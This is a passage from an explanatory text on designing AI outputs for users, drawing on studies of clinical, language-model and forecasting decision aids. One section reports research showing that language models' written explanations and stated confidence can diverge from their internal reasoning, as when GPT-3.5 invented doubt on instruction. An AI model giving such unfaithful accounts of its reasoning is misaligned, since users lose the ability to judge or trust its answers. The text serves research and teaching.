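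The fixed grid of doses also caused problems. The developers set its boundaries so that each level covered a similar number of past cases. Since patients received little fluid in most four-hour steps, the levels were low. The third of the five was 75 millilitres over four hours, and one clinician said of it, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Guidelines for septic patients with low blood pressure recommend about 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 2.1 litres, or 28 times the 75 millilitres.

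Recommendations in four-hour steps suited stable patients. For unstable patients, clinicians wanted to give some fluid, check after an hour or two if it had worked, and then decide whether to give more. A recommendation that fixes the dose for four hours doesn't fit how they make that decision.

### What clinicians did with the recommendations

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients, using real records. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. The second came with a written recommendation, the third with a chart of the measurements the model had used to classify the patient's state, and the fourth with a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done.

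| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made the decision they would have made anyway |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it whole |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some part every time |

Only the three clinicians in the "consider" group treated a recommendation as something to accept or reject, which is how most measures of reliance treat it. Half the clinicians negotiated. One agreed with a vasopressor in principle but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug a couple of hours later if they didn't work. Another was glad to have an exact amount of fluid because it meant one less decision to make. Even so, the recommendation had no influence on half of the negotiators' decisions.

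Clinicians fully agreed with the model in 33% of decisions when they couldn't see its recommendation and about 42% when they could. Their agreement with the treatment that most of the study's senior doctors had chosen unaided fell from 63% to 50%. When the AI was present, 36 decisions departed from the senior doctors' choice, and only six of those fully matched the AI's recommendation. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that a recommendation can lead people away from the usual treatment without getting them to choose the recommended one.

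That can be a problem, because the model rates each combination of fluid dose and vasopressor dose. Suppose it gives these values for one patient (the figures are invented).

| | No vasopressor | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Little fluid | 60 | 84 |
| More fluid | 80 | 65 |

The model recommends little fluid with a vasopressor. A doctor who prefers more fluid and no vasopressor might compromise by giving more fluid and a vasopressor, but the model assigns that combination a lower value than either original plan. One clinician in the study similarly decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. That may have been the right treatment, since the model's values may be wrong, but a single recommendation can't show the value the model assigns to a compromise.

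The chart of alternative treatments partly solves this. It also shows near-ties, which a single recommendation would make look like firm preferences. Near-ties were common because the model often gave several treatments similar values.

Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw only text, but they didn't follow it more often. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the higher rating.

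Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising her legs to test whether more fluid would help. The model has no access to that test. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore suggest recommending a broad strategy, such as "fluids and no vasopressor", and leaving out the dose unless the exact amount is known to affect survival. A system could also compare starting both treatments at once with starting one after the other, which is closer to the question the clinicians were asking. The study used four cases chosen for disagreement and 24 clinicians from one hospital system, so it can't show how common negotiation is in ordinary practice or whether it helps patients.

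### Language models as classifiers and estimators

A language model can give findings, recommendations and explanations in the same chat window, so it is hard for users to tell which task it is doing. If the receptionist types "Will the 9:40 patient come?", she is asking for a category. With "How likely is the patient to come?" she is asking for a probability, with "Whom should I phone first?" a ranking, and with "What should I do about the 9:40?" a recommendation. The model may answer all four in paragraphs with the same confident tone. Its recommendation might include a reminder message ready to send, although she hasn't decided to send one.

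Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single text box encourages one-shot requests, and that assistants tend to give a complete answer before users have worked out what they want. Their paper draws on earlier studies and a few trials of their own, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Developers can get a probability from a language model in two ways. The model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a question has the options A, B, C and D, developers can read off the probabilities of those four letters and rescale them to add up to one. For example, 0.36, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06 become 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. If the question is open-ended, they can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true".

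They can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply, perhaps "90%", is itself generated text, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models' internal probabilities were well calibrated when the models chose among explicit options. Calibration depended on the format of the question and improved when the prompt included a few worked examples. Later results are mixed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice exam questions, while GPT-4o was slightly underconfident on trivia. When Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to state its confidence in each answer to logic questions from a law school admission test, it often gave very high figures for wrong answers.

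These questions all had known answers, but whether a patient will attend tomorrow depends partly on chance. A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be well calibrated on attendance. The clinic would have to check the model's probabilities against its own past bookings, as it would for any classifier.

The reasons in a written answer need even more caution, because they may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it. Steyvers and colleagues recorded each model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then prompted it to explain that answer. In a second experiment, they told the model to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure. One question was about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two carts then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities before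 and after the collision, as if this were a reason for doubt. The doubt came from the instruction, and the model added a reason to match. The facts in the note about the 9:40 patient may likewise have played no part in her forecast.

### How fluent answers affect belief

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's internal probability.

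The researchers measured two gaps between people and models. One, the calibration gap, compares how far people's confidence and the model's confidence are from the actual accuracy. The researchers calculate each error by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by bin size. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 90% but only 70% of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 50% and half are right. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, people's estimates had an error of about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The models' own errors were much smaller.

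The discrimination gap concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers measured it with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal probability | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

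The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, and most of it was missing from the written explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34 words. People were most confident after reading the long explanations and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

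The wording did help when it matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues set two probability thresholds. Answers below the first began with "I am not sure", those between the two with "I am somewhat sure" and those above the second with "I am sure". Both gaps narrowed. These phrases are as vague as the surgeons' "high risk", but people at least understood their order. However, the result is a simulation. The researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the probability, so no participant used a system whose wording always matched.

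People got better at spotting the model's doubtful answers, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A well-worded warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

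### Written reasons and probabilities compared

Cohen and colleagues tested whether it is better to show users internal probabilities, which may contain information that written explanations lack. They got opposite results on two kinds of problem.

In the first comparison, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a pattern from eight options. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer, by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the answer, or a probability for each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles, so the students in each of these four groups saw 80 wrong answers between them.

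People with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the wrong answers (13 of 80), and people with probabilities recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80). The differences in recovery across the four AI groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Accuracy didn't clearly differ between these groups either, at 54% to 61%. The only firm result is that all four were more accurate than people working alone, who got 25% right.

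The groups also differed in more than the form of the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, supplied the answers and explanations, while DCNet, a network built for these puzzles, supplied the probabilities, which were uncalibrated. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60% in each group, the researchers chose puzzles according to which ones each model had got right. Some of the difference in recovery may therefore come from the models or the puzzles.

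The second comparison used the law school admission questions, with 80 students in four groups.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by experts | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the group given the language model's explanations was more accurate than each of the other three, by a statistically significant margin, and was the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Recovery also differed significantly across the four groups, but the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one set may be a mistake.

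Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems because readers can compare the argument with the text of the question. Turning a description back into shapes is harder. The poor quality of the stated probabilities probably mattered too, since people are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is shown with a very high probability.

The difference between the prompts is another possible explanation. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model to explain its best choice. For the logic questions, they asked for a sentence or two on every option and how it related to the argument. A reader who sees only the case for the model's choice has to come up with the alternatives herself before she can compare them. The researchers didn't test this difference separately.

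In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing a one-sided explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

### Belief after a one-line verdict

Many systems give neither reasons nor probabilities. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 participants each viewed 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. About half of them learned how accurate the AI was. It was right about roughly 83% of the photographed people who were over 21 and 70% of those who were under.

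Those rates determine how much the verdict should change a participant's belief. Under Bayes' rule, the participant should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by the verdict's rate among people over 21 divided by its rate among people under 21. For "More likely Over 21", this ratio is 0.83 / 0.30, or about 2.8. A participant who starts at 45% has odds of 0.82, which rise to 2.3, or a probability of 69%.

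| Average first estimate | AI verdict | Average revised estimate | Estimate under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

Compared with this benchmark, people revised their estimates too much when they had been nearly certain and too little when they had been unsure. When the verdict confirmed a firm belief, their estimates hardly changed. People revised their estimates in much the same way whether or not they knew the AI's accuracy.

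The benchmark is rough because it treats the AI's verdict as independent of the participant's mistakes, although both came from the same photograph. It also treats the first estimates as accurate probabilities. Those estimates were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, so people who said 2.5% may have been right to doubt themselves. After the AI's advice, estimates were on the correct side 66% of the time, still well below the AI's 76%.

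Kovach and colleagues call these verdicts recommendations, but "More likely Over 21" is a finding, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. It still moved firm beliefs by 20 to 30 percentage points, so findings aren't always as weak as the violence flags were. The two results may be compatible, because a finding can change what people believe without changing what they do. A bouncer whose estimate that a customer is over 21 rises from 2.5% to 32% still thinks the customer is probably under 21 and turns him away.

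Like the clinic's "will miss" label, the verdict also hid how strong the evidence was. Users saw the same words whether the model's probability was 51% or 99%, and they couldn't work out which it was from the AI's overall accuracy.

### Laying out the answer

A team can use a language model without showing users a chat reply by defining the parts of the answer in advance, giving each part a fixed place on the screen, and deciding which system or rule fills it. For the 9:40 patient, the clinic might use this layout.

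| Field | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Tomorrow's 9:40 slot goes unused | Fixed by the team |
| Probability | 30% | A classifier calibrated on the clinic's past bookings |
| Points to a miss | Missed two of her last five appointments; booked eleven weeks ago | Patient's record, with dates |
| Points to attendance | Attended her last two appointments | Patient's record, with dates |
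| Not included | Calls and messages since yesterday evening | Fixed by the team |
| Suggested action | Phone, because the risk is above 20% | The clinic's cost rule |

Fixed answer fields make it clear which question the system is answering. When a language model fills in a field, developers should give it a list of permitted answers that includes "can't tell", alongside options such as "wants to cancel", "wants to reschedule" and "other" for patients' messages. They can then get a probability for each answer and test those probabilities against cases that staff have labelled.

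Showing the probability separately keeps readers from judging the strength of the evidence by the writing style. The figure should come from a model that the clinic has checked, and the language model shouldn't be allowed to restate it as "quite likely". If the system can reply only in sentences, the developers can choose the opening phrase by rule, as Steyvers and colleagues did, and keep the replies to a similar length so that a long one doesn't seem more reliable.

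**Showing the evidence separately from the forecast** gives the receptionist facts to check instead of an argument for a conclusion. A language model can help find these facts in a long record, but each one should link to the original entry. The heading shouldn't be "Why the model predicted this" unless the developers have verified that these facts affected the forecast. The list should also include facts that count against the forecast, since a summary written to support it will tend to leave them out.

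No experiment described here tested this whole layout. A receptionist with 200 patients won't read six fields for each, but she could work from the suggested actions and open the other fields when she is unsure.

A suggested action is still useful when time is short, if the user can see the rule behind it. If the receptionist sees "Phone, because the risk is above 20%", she can tell that the rule leaves out whether a call would help this particular patient.

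## Letting users check and correct the output

The receptionist can understand the rule behind "Phone, because the risk is above 20%" and still think the risk estimate is wrong. To check and correct it, she needs evidence to compare it with and a control that lets her change it. How much evidence and control she gets depends on the task type.

### What each task type lets the user do

The table assumes that nobody phones the patients, because calls complicate the checks.

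| Task type | What could show it wrong | What the user can change | What the model can learn from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category: "will miss" | The patient turns up | Accept or override the label | That the user disagreed, but not by how much |
| Number: 20 slots will go unused | The day's count, which also gives the size of the error | Shift the number up or down | The direction and size of the disagreement |
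| Probability: 30% | The share of misses among many patients given about 30% | Shift the figure for one patient, or move the threshold for acting | Direction and size from a shifted figure; nothing about patients from a moved threshold |
| Ranking: 12th on the call list | Patients lower down miss more often than patients higher up | Reorder the list | Which of two patients the user considers the greater risk |
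| Prediction set: "eczema, ringworm" | Too many lists leave out the right diagnosis | Add an option or strike one out | Which options the user takes seriously |
| Generated text: a note about a patient | A statement conflicts with the patient's record | Edit it, delete it or ask again | The wording the user prefers, and sometimes a corrected fact |

When the receptionist changes a forecast, the change records only her opinion, because nobody knows yet what the patient will do. If the team treats each override as the right answer and trains on it, the model learns to imitate her, including her mistakes. It is safer to store her change beside the original forecast, add the outcome the next day, and compare how often each was right.

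It also matters why she changes a forecast. Suppose she lowers the 9:40 patient's risk from 30% to 10% because of the call about parking, which isn't in the model's data. If the team trains the model on the new figure, the model can link the change only to data it has, such as the patient's two missed appointments. It will then underestimate the risk for patients with the same history who didn't call. A short menu of reasons, such as "patient contacted us", "record is wrong" and "forecast seems wrong", would help the team separate facts about one patient from complaints about the model.

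### Checking a probability

One patient's outcome can't prove a forecast of 30% wrong, because the forecast allows for either outcome. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single case.

One case provides a little evidence if there is a rival forecast. If the model put a patient's risk of not attending at 30% and a colleague put it at 60%, a miss would double the odds that the colleague is right, because it is twice as likely on the colleague's figure. But if the next such patient attends, the odds shift back towards the model by a factor of 1.75 (0.7 / 0.4), which nearly cancels the effect.

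Checking a predicted probability requires outcomes from many patients. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of missing an appointment, and whether one patient misses doesn't affect the others. If the model is right, the expected number of misses is 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. The count will be within two standard deviations of that, from 21 to 39, about 95% of the time. A count of 45 would therefore be a reason to doubt the model, while 37 would not.

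A serious error could go unnoticed in a range that wide. If the true risk were 40%, a group of 100 patients would still have 39 or fewer misses a little under half the time. With 1,000 patients, the range of unsurprising results narrows to between 27% and 33%, and a ten-point error would be obvious. But if ten patients a day get a forecast near 30%, the clinic needs 100 working days to collect 1,000 of them, and even longer to check the forecasts for new patients separately.

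The calculation also assumes that patients miss appointments independently of one another, but a snowstorm can keep dozens at home on the same morning. The clinic should therefore spread the check over many days and expect the counts to vary more than the formula suggests.

A receptionist can't keep this tally in her head, and she will probably remember best the patients who surprised her. The software can keep it for her and display a summary such as "Of the last 1,000 patients given about a 30% chance of missing their appointment, 310 missed it." This shows her whether such forecasts are generally reliable, though not whether the one for the 9:40 patient is right.

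### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Now suppose the receptionist phones those 100 patients and the calls prevent half of the misses, as in the earlier example. About 15 patients will miss their appointments, which is well below 21. Anyone who checks the forecasts against attendance will therefore conclude that they were double what they should have been, even though every forecast was right.

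The opposite error is harder to notice. If the model estimates a 30% risk for 100 patients whose real risk is 60%, and the calls again prevent half of the misses, 30 patients miss their appointments, exactly as forecast. The clinic then has no reason to find out that these patients should be higher on the list.

The forecast describes what happens if nobody phones the patient, so the clinic can test it only on patients nobody phoned. There are plenty of them, but most are at the bottom of the list. Their outcomes can show whether a forecast of 5% is accurate, but not whether a forecast of 50% is.

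To check the higher forecasts, the clinic could skip the reminder call for a few randomly chosen patients, as it would to measure the benefit of a call. Based on its earlier figures, skipping the call to a patient with a 30% forecast costs $2 on average, so for about $200 the clinic could learn how 100 such patients behave without a reminder. The choice has to be random because the receptionist would otherwise skip the patients she expected to come.

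A hospital can test a sepsis model's forecasts by running it silently before staff see any scores, as in the Mass General Brigham study. Doctors still treat patients on their own judgment during that time, since the hospital can't withhold treatment from those with high scores to see who gets worse. The trial therefore tests the forecasts under ordinary care and can't show whether they remain accurate once staff start responding to alerts.

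### Control and willingness to use a model

People often refuse to use a statistical model that forecasts better than they do, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts.

In Study 1, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to estimate the student's percentile rank on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and they knew that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most of them had to choose between using the model's forecasts and relying entirely on their own. The researchers randomly varied what people could do with the model's forecasts if they chose them.

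Two more studies repeated the test online, one of them with a different task.

| Study | Chose the model when its forecasts were fixed | Chose the model when they could change its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the fixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: test percentiles, 288 people | 32% | 76% (shift each by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (replace 10 of 20) | Better in both groups |
| 2: US states ranked by airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (shift each by up to 5 ranks); 77% (replace 10 of 20) | Slightly better with shifts, possibly by chance (p = 0.097); no better with replacements |
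| 3: test percentiles, 816 people | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (shift each by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles) | Better in all three groups |

The groups with fixed forecasts did worse because more people in them rejected the model, not because they were worse at forecasting. In Studies 1 and 2, another group that saw every model forecast and could use it however they liked was also more accurate than the group with fixed forecasts.

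In Study 1, people who could shift the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by less than five on average. In Study 3, people were about as willing to use the model when they could shift its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could shift them by up to ten.

Greater use of a model doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. In Study 2, people who could replace ten forecasts chose the model far more often than people who couldn't change any, but their errors were just as large. They changed the forecasts they were free to replace by an average of 4.2 ranks, nearly as much as the model's average error of 4.3. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same problem in a supplementary study and recommend limiting the size of changes instead of their number.

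Control also affected how people reacted to errors. In Study 4, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method and then learned how far off they had been. Those who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied and less confident afterward, although their forecasts were, if anything, the most accurate. People who could adjust the model didn't show this drop. When everyone could choose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been able to adjust it.

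### Token control

A small control may lead people to accept a model without improving their judgment. If a model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average, someone who can move each forecast by two percentiles can reduce that error to 15.5 at best, and only by moving every forecast in the right direction. The improvement in Study 3 came from more people using the model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants frequently made its forecasts worse, but argue that this may be worth accepting.

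That argument depends on the model being better than its users. A token control might get people to accept a poor model just as readily, and the experiments don't rule this out, because both models they tested were reasonably good. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) cites earlier research in which people became more willing to use systems they could modify, even when the modifications had no effect. A team therefore can't treat heavy use of an adjustable model as evidence that the adjustments help.

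The participants also had no information that the model lacked, whereas the receptionist often has some. If she learns that a patient at 30% is in hospital, the right figure is close to 100%, but with a ten-point limit she could raise it only to 40%. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors, while their small ones were unnecessary. Limiting the size of adjustments in those companies would block the useful ones.

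The clinic would probably do better to allow changes of any size and ask for a reason for large ones. The receptionist could then enter what she knows about the patient in hospital, and the clinic could check later whether her large changes made the forecasts more accurate.

### Seeing how the model works

Users might catch more errors if they could see how a model reaches its answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as a bathroom or a square foot of floor space.

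Some people saw a version of the model with two features, and others saw one with eight. In each group, some saw the amounts in the formula and others saw only which features it used. The researchers chose the apartments and built the formulas so that, with one exception, everybody saw the same predicted prices. Any difference in how people responded to those prices therefore came from how the model looked.

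The most revealing case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the second and third raised the predicted price by $700,000. Anyone who could see that figure had a good clue that the prediction was far too high.

In the first experiment, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who couldn't see it. The two-feature formula helped people guess the model's predictions, but they didn't follow its sensible predictions any more closely. The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the whole country, and had similar results.

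The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model. The researchers suspected that the formula's details had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing out that it was unusual. People who saw the formula but not the message again corrected less, while those who saw both did as well as everyone else.

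The participants were members of the public using a very simple model, so the results may not apply to an experienced estate agent. But they suggest that the receptionist would gain more from seeing "first appointment, no attendance history" beside a forecast than from a table of the model's weights. She can see from the message which forecast to doubt, but she would have to work that out from the weights while 199 other patients wait.

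Asking her to estimate each patient's risk before she sees the forecast might also help. She doesn't have time to do this for 200 patients, but she could do it for the few ranked just above and below the 20th place, where a correction would change whom she phones.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

A software fault at Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline gave researchers a rare chance to study whether professionals can correct faulty output when making real decisions. After the county introduced its screening score in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so call screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculates the scores and compares them with the screeners' decisions up to the end of 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

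Screeners often compensated when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

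They were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate a family with an inflated score only when that score was among the highest. When the screen showed that an investigation was mandatory, they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated 66% of these cases overall, and still investigated 57% of those that the correct score would not have made mandatory.

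The screeners could have produced these results without noticing a software fault. They had the caller's allegation and the county's original records, which the fault had not altered, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A screener who read the records carefully and paid little attention to the score would have seemed to be correcting it. But screeners as a group didn't ignore the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases with correct scores in the mandatory range, up from 58% of similar cases before.

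The researchers could only study past decisions, so they couldn't test which of these conditions mattered. The corrected score is also a forecast, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. Still, the screeners had a separate source of evidence about the case, which the apartment buyers lacked.

A worker who starts after a tool arrives may never learn to use that evidence. The clinic could have a new receptionist spend a week or two drawing up call lists from the booking records before she sees any forecasts. She would then have some basis for disagreeing with them.

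### Corrections that teach the model

Some systems let users correct individual outputs and also change how the model treats later cases. Users need to understand the model better to change how it treats later cases than to correct a single output.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) reports on a study in which 62 people used an internet radio service that chose songs for them. They could rate a song, say that it was too mellow, tell the station to prefer garage rock, or ban music from the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on using the service, and a randomly chosen half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar.

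The researchers measured how sound each person's mental model was with six questions about which action would achieve a given result. Each right answer earned 1 to 4 points, depending on the person's confidence, and each wrong answer lost points on the same scale, so totals could range from −24 to 24. The people with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first day and the fifth. Neither group's average changed clearly in between, so a few days of use did not make up for the missing lesson.

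Kulesza and colleagues also found that people whose mental models improved most were more likely to get the radio working to their satisfaction. Better understanding may have led to better corrections, or people who enjoyed adjusting the radio may have learned more about it. Satisfaction is a fair measure for a music service, because the listener decides what counts as a good song, but the clinic's receptionist could be satisfied with corrections that made the forecasts worse.

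### Explanations without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability*, studied what happens when people can see a model's reasoning but can't respond to it. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a model had labeled "hockey" or "baseball". Some saw the three words that most influenced each decision. Some could correct the model's label, others could tell it which three words it should have used, and the rest could give no feedback.

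The first experiment used a weak model that was right about 76% of the time. Showing the influential words made people more frustrated and less trusting, while letting them give feedback had the opposite effects. People who saw the words but could not respond therefore had the worst experience. The comments suggest that people were mostly annoyed at how bad the words were, though the researchers had expected this group to resent errors they couldn't fix.

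Some of that loss of trust was probably justified. In the second experiment, the model was correct about 94% of the time, and people who saw its words were more likely than others to call it good enough. Explanations seem to have helped people recognize both the weak model and the strong one. A team that judged explanations only by whether they raised trust would have removed them from the weak model, where users most needed the warning.

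When the researchers later applied people's feedback to the weak model, its accuracy rose to 83.6% with the corrected labels and 86.2% with the suggested words. Showing people an explanation barely changed how useful their feedback was. These corrections worked because anyone can read an email and tell which sport it is about. The receptionist's overrides are guesses about tomorrow, so they can't be expected to improve the clinic's model as reliably.

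Many people also misunderstood when a model learns. Among those who had given the weak model no feedback, 53% expected it to get right an email it had previously got wrong. Only 13% explained that it had nothing to learn from. A receptionist with the same belief might see the model make a mistake about new patients, assume the model will correct itself, and never report the mistake.

### Does correcting a model lower trust in it?

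In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that asking users for corrections reduced their trust in the system. They had 153 people check whether a system had drawn boxes around the human faces in 90 pictures. One group only marked each picture as right or wrong. The other also fixed the boxes and believed the system was learning from the corrections. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance, with mistakes in 18 pictures.

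People who fixed the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the session as though it had learned from their corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake makes it easier to remember.

Smith-Renner and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since feedback raised trust in their weak model. But the participants who suggested words to that model also rated it as less accurate than those who gave no feedback, which fits the idea that corrections draw attention to errors. The participants who suggested words expected the model to use their suggestions afterwards, so they may have meant that they would trust the improved version.

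In July 2026 the same team, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, reported three experiments on the same question in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. The first repeated the face task with 107 people, partly using data from the 2020 study, and tested the effect of fixing boxes separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. That belief made no clear difference. People who fixed boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their trust did not clearly differ. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports lower trust.

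The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a model that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could change the model's list of the five most relevant words, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. They did not trust the model less, or think it less accurate, than participants who gave simpler feedback or none. All the groups thought the model improved during the session, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

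Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting an obvious mistake feels like repairing a faulty product, while changing a list of words feels like teaching the system to think as the user does. That is plausible, but the text task differed from the face task in other ways, such as showing people the reasons for each decision. Nobody has varied how subjective a correction is while keeping everything else the same. The systems in these studies also didn't learn during the session, so the results can't show how people react when their corrections work.

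### Two kinds of correction at the clinic

Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction advise designers to make it easy to edit, refine or recover from a wrong output. For longer-term use, they separately advise designers to invite detailed feedback and show users how their actions will affect the system later. There is good reason to keep these two kinds of correction apart, because many people in the studies of feedback expected a model to learn when it had no means of doing so.

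At the clinic, the receptionist could have separate controls for today's list and the model. The list control would let her change a patient's risk or position, and the list would update at once. The original forecast would stay visible beside her figure, so a colleague who took over the calls could see what she had changed.

The second would let her report a general problem, such as forecasts that always seem too low for new patients. It should show what happens next, for example "The team reviews reports on the first Monday of the month. Today's forecasts will not change." The team can use reports like this to decide what to check. It can then test her suspicion by comparing the forecasts with the attendance of new patients whom nobody phoned.

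## Testing whether users understand the output

The receptionist can't use either control well if she misreads the forecast. If she thinks 30% is the share of appointments this patient skips, she will "correct" forecasts that were right and report problems that don't exist. The team can check for this misreading before release by giving a short test to her and a few people who do the same job.

### A test to run before release

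In the test, users explain in their own words what the output means, predict what the model will show for new cases, pick out cases where it is likely to be wrong, and say what they would do. The sample questions below assume the clinic's screen shows each patient's chance of missing tomorrow's appointment if nobody phones them.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | What the wrong answer suggests |
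|---|---|---|---|
| What does the 30% beside the 9:40 patient mean? | "Of 100 patients with this figure, about 30 would miss tomorrow's appointment if we didn't phone." | "She skips 30% of her appointments." | The user has the wrong idea of what the 30% is a share of |
| She rings to ask about parking. What will the screen show now, and what do you think her real chance is? | "Still 30%, because the model doesn't get today's calls. I'd say 10%." | "It'll drop to 10%." | The user thinks the model knows what she knows |
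| Which forecast would you check first: 50% for a patient with 40 past bookings, or 15% for a patient on her first visit? | "The first visit. It has no history to go on." | "The 50%. The computer can't make up its mind." | The user confuses an uncertain outcome with an unreliable forecast |
| You have calls left. Do you phone a patient at 22%? | "Yes, that's above 20%." | "No, she'll probably come." | The user is applying a threshold of 50% |
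| Would you give the 9:40 slot to somebody else? | "No. Seven in ten patients like her turn up." | "Yes, she's on the call list." | The user reads a place on the list as a certainty |

The parking question asks for two figures because one figure wouldn't show whether the user was predicting the patient's outcome or the model's output. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment with the same two-part design. Participants saw a new case without the model's prediction and estimated both the true value and what the model would predict.

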